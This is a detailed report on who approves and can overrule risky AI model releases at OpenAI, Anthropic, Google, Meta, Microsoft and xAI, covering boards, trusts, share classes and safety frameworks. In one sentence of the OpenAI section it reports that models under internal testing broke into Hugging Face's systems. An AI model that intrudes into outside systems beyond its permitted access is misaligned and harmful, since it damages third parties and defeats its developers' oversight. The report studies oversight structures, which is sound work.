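The conditions are in the restructuring agreements, a memorandum with California's attorney general and a statement by Delaware's. Both officials supervise charities, and Delaware's legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

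Under the Attorney General of California's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come from a special class of shares, Class N, which only the Foundation's board can decide to give up.

Stockholders other than the Foundation have limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can dismiss a director, but the other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to favour it. The other stockholders also could not choose the replacement, so if they removed a director they found too cautious, the Foundation could appoint someone equally cautious.

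A PBC's directors normally balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests. Under the agreements, however, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's certificate of incorporation, so the directors cannot treat it as an ordinary policy. In the disputed launch, a director could not use the sales lost to a month's delay as a reason to vote for keeping the date.

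The rule removes profit as a justification, but a director who cares about profit could still argue that humanity would be worse off if a less careful competitor launched first. That argument might be true, or it might be a respectable way to defend a commercial preference.

It is also unclear how far below the board the rule applies. The memorandum applies it to the company's directors and the members of the SSC, while the chief executive or a delegate makes the ordinary release decision. Not For Private Gain treats it as binding the company's safety decisions more generally, including those that employees make about testing. A good argument for this view is that executives get their authority from the board, and a board that may not trade safety for profit should not be able to let its executives do so. But the memorandum does not explicitly extend the rule below the board.

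The SSC's powers are broader than those of a typical board committee. It belongs to the Foundation, and a contract between the Foundation and the company gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require safeguards and halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds. If the testers in the disputed launch cannot show that the model has crossed a threshold, the chief executive could reasonably say that the framework permits the launch, but the SSC could still order the extra month.

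The SSC oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", but the strongest measure the memorandum lists is halting a release. Models can also be dangerous before release, as in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The SSC's approval right may well allow it to stop a training run or keep a model away from employees, but the memorandum does not explicitly give it either power.

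The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The chair also receives the information that directors regularly get and anything else they receive about safety. This makes the committee less dependent on briefings, but it doesn't help if executives never tell the board about a problem.

The company must also provide, free of charge, the staff, research and models that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The SSC could presumably use this right to have the company's engineers run tests it chooses. Those engineers would still depend on the company for pay and promotion, so it would help if the Foundation also hired some people directly.

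The attorneys general left one weakness at the top of this structure, because the Foundation must notify California before it materially changes the SSC's authority but does not need the state's consent. An attorney general who objected might argue that the directors had breached their duties to the mission. Without such a challenge, the committee keeps its power only as long as the Foundation's board wants it to.

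### How the SSC has used its power

The committee began with much less independence. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was one of its four members, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later that year. In September 2024, the board made the SSC an independent oversight committee, and Altman left it. OpenAI reported then that the SSC had reviewed the safety tests of its o1 model and the criteria for launching it.

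The best evidence of what the committee has done since then comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony that the SSC twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". Many other times, its questions or requests for more data before a final review also delayed a model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

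This is better evidence than a written power that nobody has used, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or what worried its members. The public also does not know what the SAG had recommended, or whether the chief executive had already approved the releases. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether the SSC overruled anyone in either case. It may have stopped executives who were ready to launch, or asked for time they already expected to take.

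The lack of resistance is similarly hard to interpret. Executives may comply without being forced because they know the SSC can compel them, or the committee may have asked only for delays that did the company little harm. A case in which the SSC held back an important model while a competitor launched would be more informative, but no such case is public.

The informal delays suggest that the committee's ability to ask questions may matter more in practice than its power to halt a release. If the company cannot complete the final review until it has answered the committee's questions, a request for another test can delay the release without a confrontation. To use this power well, the SSC has to learn about a problem early enough and know which test to ask for. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warning signs before the Hugging Face incident, though OpenAI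 has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

### Can the SSC act independently?

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain argues that even conscientious directors would struggle to keep their duties to the two organisations apart. The overlap also weakens the Foundation's strongest formal power, which is to dismiss the company's directors. If those directors neglected the mission, mostly the same people would have to decide whether to dismiss them.

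The overlap has some value because directors who sit on both boards hear about the company's plans early, and the company might find it easier to withhold information from a Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders. But Kolter's right to attend the company's meetings provides much of this benefit without the divided loyalty. The agreements also require annual training for directors who serve on both boards, given by outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer. An officer of the company seems poorly placed to teach directors when to put the Foundation first.

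In their May 2025 letter, OpenAI's lawyers defended the nonprofit's board as stronger than ever. An anonymous former employee told Lovely that this was false and that the board was "packed with a supermajority of Sam loyalists". This is one person's opinion and predates several appointments, so it is weak evidence. The structural objection does not depend on it, because loyalty to the company can affect even directors who have no obligation to Altman.

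The Foundation's wealth creates another possible conflict. Its stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could lead the SSC to favour speed over caution. The directors would not receive the money themselves, but they might reasonably think of the medical research it could fund. The mission-only rule should keep that consideration out of safety decisions, since the Foundation is itself a stockholder, though a director might reply that funding medical research is part of the mission.

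Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Since the restructuring, David Vélez and Robin Vince have joined both boards, and each runs a company that OpenAI profiles on its website as a customer. Not For Private Gain warns that this may create conflicts of interest. A customer may want early access to a new model, but it also has reason to fear an unsafe one. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide which of its members qualify. OpenAI could answer part of this criticism by publishing the standard the board applies.

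A shortage of time and staff may be a more immediate problem than divided loyalty. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants, but in early September 2026 it still had no chief executive. A few part-time directors can settle an occasional dispute if someone else prepares the evidence, but they are unlikely to notice a pattern of small failures across thousands of test runs. The Foundation already has the right to demand more help, so its board shares the responsibility if the committee lacks staff.

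The criticism about the scope of "safety and security" is the hardest to assess because OpenAI has not publicly defined the phrase. The phrase determines when directors must ignore profit and when the SSC has a right of approval. The details are in a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024 and in the contract between the Foundation and the company. OpenAI has published neither, though it must give California's attorney general a copy of the contract.

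If executives choose which questions go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), they control much of its power. Not For Private Gain asks whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which executives could treat as either an ordinary sale or a safety decision. They might also treat a technique that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor as an engineering matter.

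A flexible definition has advantages, because a fixed list would miss dangers that nobody foresaw when writing it, but that is not a good reason to keep the contract secret.

### What has changed since September 2026

In September 2026, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. From 2017 to 2021, he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. According to the Foundation, he is one of its directors but only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would join both boards.

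The appointment answers some of the criticism by giving the SSC a second member with deep technical knowledge and no seat on the company's board. Christiano has also criticized the industry. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports his warning that AI companies, including OpenAI, are not on course to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. The Foundation said it wanted people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

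But Christiano is only one member of the committee and serves part-time. When the Foundation announced the appointment, Christiano was also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. To avoid a conflict of interest, Christiano agreed to stay out of all of the center's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations, so the government has lost Christiano's help in those areas.

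The appointment may also fulfil one of OpenAI's promises. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, had to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Kolter and Christiano are two such directors. California's memorandum differs slightly in requiring "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

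If "current" means the people who were directors in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and one of those directors would have to leave the company's board. If it means anyone serving as a director at the end of the year, OpenAI has kept the promise. Delaware's wording makes the second, more lenient reading plausible, but removing an existing director from the company's board would have reduced the overlap further.

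OpenAI also has to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but it is unclear whether OpenAI published it by then. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to disclose when the SSC delayed or halted releases, how the committee learned of safety incidents, and how many people and how much money supported its work. The memorandum requires none of these details, so OpenAI could comply by reporting on useful products and scientific discoveries without mentioning the committee.

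A stock market listing would put the arrangement under more pressure, but it would not by itself end the Foundation's control. In September, Not For Private Gain noted reports that OpenAI planned to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. The memorandum does not mention a listing, and the Foundation can appoint directors as long as it holds its Class N shares. The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change that would materially weaken those shares.

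A public listing could make the SSC's power to halt releases harder to use. If the SSC halted a major release at a listed company, the share price might fall the same day, and employees and investors would see how much the decision had cost them. Executives who accepted earlier delays without complaint might resist that one. The SSC's approval right also rests on a separate contract, so Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the contract would survive a listing.

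## Who decides at Anthropic, and who can overrule them?

A group who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. The founders included the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Anthropic's shares began trading on the stock market on November 19, 2026, and OpenAI is reportedly planning a similar listing.

The listing gave public investors very little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) chooses most of the directors, and the seven founders can outvote all other stockholders on almost everything else. It is less clear who can stop a release that the chief executive wants.

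### Who holds which shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, describes five classes of shares, two of which consist of a single share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Does it carry a financial stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General stockholder matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
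| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | The election and removal of a majority of the directors | No |

Many technology companies give their founders extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic has gone further than most in separating votes from ownership. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and the founders' combined shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away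 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing any of the Class F share's votes. New stock cannot dilute those votes either.

### Who wins three different votes

The trustees elect four of the seven board members by voting their single share, and nobody else votes on those seats. They could therefore put an AI safety researcher on the board even if the founders and the large investment funds objected.

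The founders have enough votes to decide the other three seats. If every public investor voted against Daniela Amodei's re-election and the founders supported it, the founders would win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Their margin would be larger in practice, since they also own Class A shares.

A shareholder proposal works the same way. Suppose an investor proposes that Anthropic publish its safety team's recommendation after every major release. If the founders agree to oppose the proposal, it fails, even if every other stockholder supports it. Public investors can decide the result only when the founders are divided. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A proposal with 60% of the Class A votes would then pass with 60% overall. But even a proposal that passes is usually only advisory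 at American companies, because the law puts directors in charge of managing the business.

Investors can still influence Anthropic without votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google has no ordinary vote on whether Anthropic delays a model, but a delay that reduced revenue could make that money harder to obtain. Even directors chosen by the trust would have to consider this, because the company needs the money.

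### How secure is the trust's majority?

The trust's majority is four seats out of seven, so a single vacancy can remove it. Jay Kreps, a director, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not filled the seat by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer who examined the company's certificate of incorporation. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three, including both Amodeis, chosen by stockholders. Under the certificate in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest.

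If the board had deadlocked over a launch, the tie-break could have let Dario Amodei settle the vote on his own decision. The trust could have prevented this by appointing someone to the vacant seat, so its delay was partly responsible for the weakness. If the tie-break survived the listing, any future vacancy among the trust's four seats would have the same effect.

Anthropic's employees provide another check on the trust. Under the prospectus, they can vote their Class E shares on only a few matters. The board's nominating committee appears to be able to refer one of the trust's directors to such a vote. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

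A good argument for such a check is that the trustees might choose a director who is incompetent or hostile to the mission. Employees are well placed to notice because they know much more about the company than its outside investors do, and the founders cannot vote Class E shares. But many employees own company stock, so they stand to lose money if a cautious director delays a profitable model.

The nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, also decides when to use the procedure. Stock exchange rules normally require the committee's members to be independent of management. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The exemption has therefore given a founder a role in challenging the trust's choices.

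If the trust's side lost one director, it would have three until someone filled the seat. The founders would not gain control of the board, but much would then depend on whether the trust could immediately choose a replacement with the same views.

### Who chooses the trustees?

Four of the trust's five seats were filled when Anthropic published its prospectus. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

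Trustees serve one-year terms, and the existing trustees elect new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when announcing an earlier appointment. The founders helped select the first trustees. Legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

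Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, so they can replace a colleague simply by electing someone else when the term ends. This also makes it easier for the group to drop a member who often disagrees with the others. By contrast, a Federal Reserve governor's 14-year term protects an unpopular official until it ends. The trust agreement determines whether anyone can remove an Anthropic trustee mid-term.

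The trustees hold no equity, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they may still become close to the company in other ways. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said the new trustee would also contribute to its economic research. Working with the staff is a good way to learn what is happening inside the company, but someone who helps produce Anthropic's research may find it harder to judge the company as an outsider would.

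The trustees' expertise is a more serious concern for release decisions. In the prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the fields the trust is meant to cover, yet none of the four trustees made their career in it. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, did, but he left the trust in 2024 to work for the US government and now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Mowshowitz considers the LTBT a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

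This may be the right choice if the trust's only job is to appoint directors. A former central banker does not need to know how to test a model to recognise a director who gives in to pressure. The trustees would struggle more if they had to judge a technical dispute themselves, as they might in the disputed launch.

### What the trust must be told

Anthropic's certificate entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could materially affect the business or its organisation. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice gives the trustees time to ask their directors to intervene.

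The trustees' right to notice covers only events on the list. If Anthropic gave another company a copy of a powerful model, the trustees would presumably hear about it beforehand. But the right to notice of a transfer may not cover an ordinary release, because Anthropic sells access over the internet while the model itself stays on computers it controls or rents.

Accounts of the trust's power over such actions differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The certificate, as loops reads it, gives the trustees notice and leaves the blocking to the directors they elect. The two accounts are compatible if the trust blocks decisions through its directors, but a majority of the board would have to act in time.

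The trust agreement could settle many of these points. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz reported that Anthropic had not disclosed the trust's terms, and loops had also found no public copy of the agreement. A separate voting agreement was also secret, so it could have limited how the trustees choose directors. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with the prospectus, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement is among them. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how secure the trustees are.

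### How the structure can change

The trust has no end date but is not permanent. Before the listing, converting its special share into ordinary stock required the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several share classes. The certificate gave other stockholders no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that any such power must lie in the unpublished trust agreement.

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described a failsafe that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company argued that this was needed because the trust was an experiment and might go wrong. If that provision survives and the founders' 50.1% counts towards the majority, investors could not use it without the founders. The founders would also need support from other stockholders, since 50.1% is well short of the large majority required.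 Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now needs substantial agreement from several parties.

Anthropic has also provided for the trust's special share to disappear or pass to someone else. It told investors that these provisions "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". According to KSL, the directors would have to follow the company's public benefit provisions even if the new holder had no commitment to the mission. This protection is weak because the public benefit provisions let directors balance the mission against profit, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

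The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven remaining in their jointly owned company. Most of them are young or middle-aged, so that could take decades. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so outside investors would need more than one year to replace all the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

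Until then, each side can obstruct the other. The trust's directors have the votes to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive if all four seats are filled and all four directors agree. The founders can't stop them with the Class F share, but they can keep their own board seats and try to win over the employees. The formal authority to dismiss a chief executive may be of little use if most of the staff would leave too.

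### Who approves a release?

Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, decided whether to proceed with a model that might have crossed a capability threshold. If they decided to proceed, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the trust before going ahead, but they did not need the approval of either. The board approved changes to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

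Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026 and loosened some of its promises, but appears to have left these two officers in charge. The trust appears to have gained the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Requiring two people to agree could change the outcome of the disputed launch. A Responsible Scaling Officer who sided with the testers could withhold approval, which OpenAI's advisory group cannot do. The chief executive would then have to persuade the officer, replace them or break the policy.

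How much this protects the public depends on who holds the job. Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, is a co-founder of Anthropic. A founder can disagree with the chief executive without fearing for their career. But his appointment means that both people who approve a release come from the group that controls the Class F share and have a large financial interest in the company's success.

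If the two officers agree to launch, the board can still order a delay, because Delaware law puts it in charge of the business. But it's possible that nobody has to ask the board first, and Frazier found no requirement in the prospectus to do so. Without one, the directors aren't guaranteed a decision before the launch. Sharing the evidence with them is a weaker requirement than asking for their consent.

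At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. According to loops, the trust chose both directors, so neither owes their seat to the founders. Narasimhan also has long experience in an industry that tests dangerous products before selling them.

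But unlike OpenAI's SSC, this committee isn't backed by a promise to a public authority. Anthropic's directors also aren't bound by a rule like the one requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety questions. In the disputed launch, an Anthropic director could openly argue that a month's delay would cost too much.

The trustees would have the longest route to stopping the release. They could advise the officers to wait, then urge their four directors to order a delay. If the directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. This might work in a disagreement about the company's direction that lasts several months, but it is a poor way to stop a launch ten days away unless the directors give in to the threat of removal.

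### Can the trustees do too little or too much?

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter use the term "mission guardians" for people in the trustees' position, who do not answer to investors but may decide how much profit to give up for a company's mission. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians who choose their own successors may do too little or too much for the mission.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Fortune (2026) reports that several American states responded by selling almost $1 billion of their pension funds' Unilever holdings. Fried told Fortune that the board's members "could do whatever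 they wanted", even if it harmed Unilever, and that Unilever could not easily remove them.

Someone who shared the board's view of the territories might say the board did exactly what it was created to do. The example still shows that guardians can impose large costs on other people without bearing any themselves, and that much depends on how they interpret a mission. Anthropic's mission, to develop AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", is even more open to interpretation than a food company's social mission.

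Anthropic's trustees have less opportunity to go too far than the board of Ben & Jerry's had, because they choose directors and do not run any part of the business. Those directors owe duties to the stockholders as well as to the mission, and the employee vote gives insiders a way to resist an extreme choice. The trustees could still elect four directors who want to stop developing powerful models altogether. Those directors would have to defend stopping as a balance between the mission and investors' interests, and Delaware's courts would probably accept that defence.

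The greater danger seems to be that trustees do too little. A trustee who stays quiet faces no angry investors and no lawsuit from people a model harms. Trustees rely on Anthropic for much of their information, and it is hard to confront leaders they know and admire. They might also reasonably worry that intervening would help a less careful competitor. The board seat that stayed empty for at least four months is slight evidence that trustees do too little, though finding a good director for such a company takes time.

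Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to much the same weakness that McDonnell and Rozenshtein saw in the public benefit corporation. It explained in 2023 that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answer to the public. The trust was meant to correct this by giving the power to appoint directors to people who gain nothing from higher profits.

The law professor John Morley and two co-authors explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the trust would first elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The gradual start let Anthropic see how the trustees behaved before they controlled the board. It also limited the damage if the design was bad, which partly answers Fried's complaint that nobody can correct the guardians.

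The case for the trust is persuasive for the directors, who now have to explain themselves to a body that can dismiss them and has no stake in the share price. An ordinary company's directors do not. The case does not extend to the trustees, because the people with the best prospect of overruling them appear to be the founders and employees, whose decisions the trust exists to check. These insiders would have a reason, and possibly a way, to respond if the trustees did too much. They would have less reason to object to trustees who did too little, and the public would have no way to replace those trustees.

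Without the trust, the founders could use their 50.1% to elect the whole board, so Fried and Reiter's argument doesn't show that Anthropic would be better off without it. A better response would be to give someone outside the company a role in choosing or questioning the trustees.

### What the company reports to the public

Anthropic intends to release its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) publicly every year, which is more than Delaware law requires. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work".

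The report measures progress towards five goals. Anthropic wants the technical problems of AI safety solved, safety practices adopted everywhere and backed by law, democracy and global stability strengthened, prosperity expanded, and AI's benefits shared by everyone. The foreword gives examples of useful work, such as security specialists using Claude to find more than 33,000 serious software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

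Readers can learn from this report whether Anthropic's products do good, but not whether the company makes release decisions well. A company could help to repair thousands of programs and still ignore its testers' warnings about the next model. None of the report's five main headings covers who approved a release, who objected or how often the board intervened. OpenAI's critics want similar details about that company's Safety and Security Committee.

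The report ends with a commentary from the trustees, after the company's assessment of itself. This lets them regularly address the public in their own name. The commentary would be most valuable when they disagreed with the board, since a public objection from Bernanke or Shah could embarrass the company without the trust having to remove anyone. But it appears in Anthropic's own publication. The trustees would be more independent if they also had a website, a budget and a clear right to publish an objection without the company's consent.

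### Anthropic's own questions about power

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to explain how the model should behave and why. It says Claude should refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Its tests of legitimacy are whether someone gained power through a process widely recognised as fair, remains subject to meaningful checks, and acts openly. These tests are mainly meant for dangers such as coups and rigged elections, not corporate matters such as share classes, but they are also useful for judging Anthropic.

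The founders gained their authority through a process that was fair to investors. They built a business that people wanted to invest in, and Anthropic told new stockholders plainly that their votes would rarely matter. Investors who disliked those terms could buy something else. But people who neither bought shares nor use Claude never accepted any terms.

Anthropic's record on checks is mixed. The trust is a real check on the founders because it elects most of the board, and a Responsible Scaling Officer who withholds approval could be a check on the chief executive. Listing also makes it easier to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can sue over that duty if they together hold $2 million of its shares. Before the listing, they needed 2% of the company. But few such lawsuits are likely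 to succeed, because courts defer to directors.

The prospectus greatly improved openness by disclosing the founders' voting power and what would end it. Keeping the trust's terms secret is harder to excuse, because publishing the rules for appointing and removing five trustees would not help anyone misuse a model.

In the constitution, Anthropic also argues that Claude should accept the company's oversight for now because current laws and norms make it responsible for training and overseeing Claude. Anthropic does not claim to be wiser or more virtuous than anyone else. The argument therefore avoids what Estlund called the expert/boss fallacy, which is to treat knowledge as a right to rule.

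But it bases Anthropic's authority on the same general permission to run a business that lets any developer release a model. That is a sensible reason for Claude not to choose its own overseer, but a weaker reason for the public to accept the founders' judgement about a dangerous release, because citizens can change the laws that leave that decision to the founders.

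## Who decides at Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI?

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have no trust or nonprofit above their boards. At Google, Meta and xAI's parent company, SpaceX, one or two founders hold most of the votes, so they can choose the directors who are supposed to supervise management. Microsoft has one class of ordinary shares and no controlling shareholder.

| | Who approves a risky release? | Who can reverse the approval? | Who controls the votes? |
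|---|---|---|---|
| Google | An unnamed "governance function" | Senior executives and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 52.7% together |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Mark Zuckerberg as chief executive, and the board | Zuckerberg, with about 61% |
| Microsoft | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The chief executive and the board | Nobody |
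| xAI | Nobody named | Elon Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, and SpaceX's board | Musk, with about 82% |

None of the four safety frameworks includes a procedure for overturning an approved release, so the third column follows from ordinary company law.

### Who signs off on the launch?

At Microsoft, the executive officers responsible for AI governance would make the final decision on the disputed launch. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), staff send these officers the test results and a recommendation. Staff must argue in the recommendation that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that customers can use the model securely. The officers must also check that staff prepared the case in good faith.

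That check is useful, but Microsoft does not require the recommendation to include dissenting views. If the testers lost the argument lower down, the officers might never learn that anyone had wanted another month. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce, though its own staff decide what is sufficient. (For OpenAI's models, the two companies set up a joint deployment safety board.)

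Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk rate how dangerous a model would be without safeguards. One passage then lets either official approve the release, demand more safeguards or ask for further tests, but another says deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who could apparently approve a launch even if the director sided with testers against it. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree.

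Employees who think Meta has broken its own policy can report this confidentially, and Meta promises to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to an internal governance team and to the same two officials, so a report that the Chief AI Officer ignored a warning would also go to that officer.

Meta does better on giving reasons. For each major release, it promises to publish a report that explains why it deployed the model and describes the internal process that led to the recommendation to deploy. If Meta keeps that promise, it will largely meet Daniels and Sabin's condition that decision-makers publish their reasons.

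It is harder to find out who decides at Google. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers models that reach a "critical capability level", meaning they could cause severe harm without safeguards. Google releases such a model only after "the appropriate governance function" has reviewed a safety case and found the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not identify this function. Google DeepMind's 2025 summary of an earlier version was only slightly more specific, calling the reviewer a "corporate governance body".

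Google added a section on governance in April 2026, but it is three sentences long and names nobody. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability. According to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement*, Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, oversees the teams responsible for AI policy and co-chairs an internal Trust & Compliance Council. This council may be the "governance function", but Alphabet does not say so.

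Google's rules let staff consider, when they assess the remaining risk, whether similar models with weaker safeguards are already public. If the competitor launched first, Google could argue that its own release added little danger. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

xAI gives even less information. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises to proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", without saying who determines this. The governance section is two sentences long. xAI also assigns "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but does not explain whether one of them could stop a launch.

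### What happened to xAI's public benefit status?

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a Delaware public benefit corporation. According to The Decoder, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* reports that xAI gave up this status in May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI.

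Losing the yearly report probably mattered more than losing the directors' weak duty to balance profit against the public interest, because the report would have given the public an outside assessment to examine.

xAI is now part of SpaceX, a Texas corporation that bought it in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Musk's Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board. In a second amendment, SpaceX estimated that Musk would hold about 82% of all votes after the listing.

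Musk has enough control of SpaceX "to elect or eject a majority of the board outright", as Fortune (2026) put it. New Space Economy (2026) reports that, according to SpaceX's filing, no one but Musk can fire him. Other shareholders must take disputes to private arbitration, and they need $1 million or 3% of the shares to make a proposal. SpaceX's directors could formally order xAI to delay a model against Musk's wishes, but he could replace most of them.

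### Would other shareholders be more careful?

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar. He is founder, chairman and chief executive. He has about 61% of the votes but owns roughly 13% of the stock, according to *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*, a shareholder proposal published by the investor network PRI. The proposal asked Meta to count each share class's votes separately, so that everyone could see when outside investors disagreed with Zuckerberg. Shareholders rejected a series of proposals from outside investors at Meta's 2026 annual meeting, Barchart reports.

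Control at Alphabet is less concentrated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, puts Page's share of the votes at 27.4% and Brin's at 25.3%. Together they can outvote all other stockholders, but neither has a majority alone, so other stockholders could decide the outcome if the two disagreed.

The analysis also estimates how the June 2026 votes would have gone without the founders and other insiders. Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class, so the calculation assumes that every holder of the ten-vote shares voted with the board. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31% support, but would have won about 96% among the remaining stockholders.

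Outside shareholders seem much less interested in using their votes to supervise AI. A Canadian church's pension plan proposed writing AI oversight into the charter of the board's audit committee. The proposal won 3.7% of the vote, and would have won only about 11.5% without the insiders' shares. A proposal for a report on AI-generated misinformation would also have failed without those shares, with about 29%.

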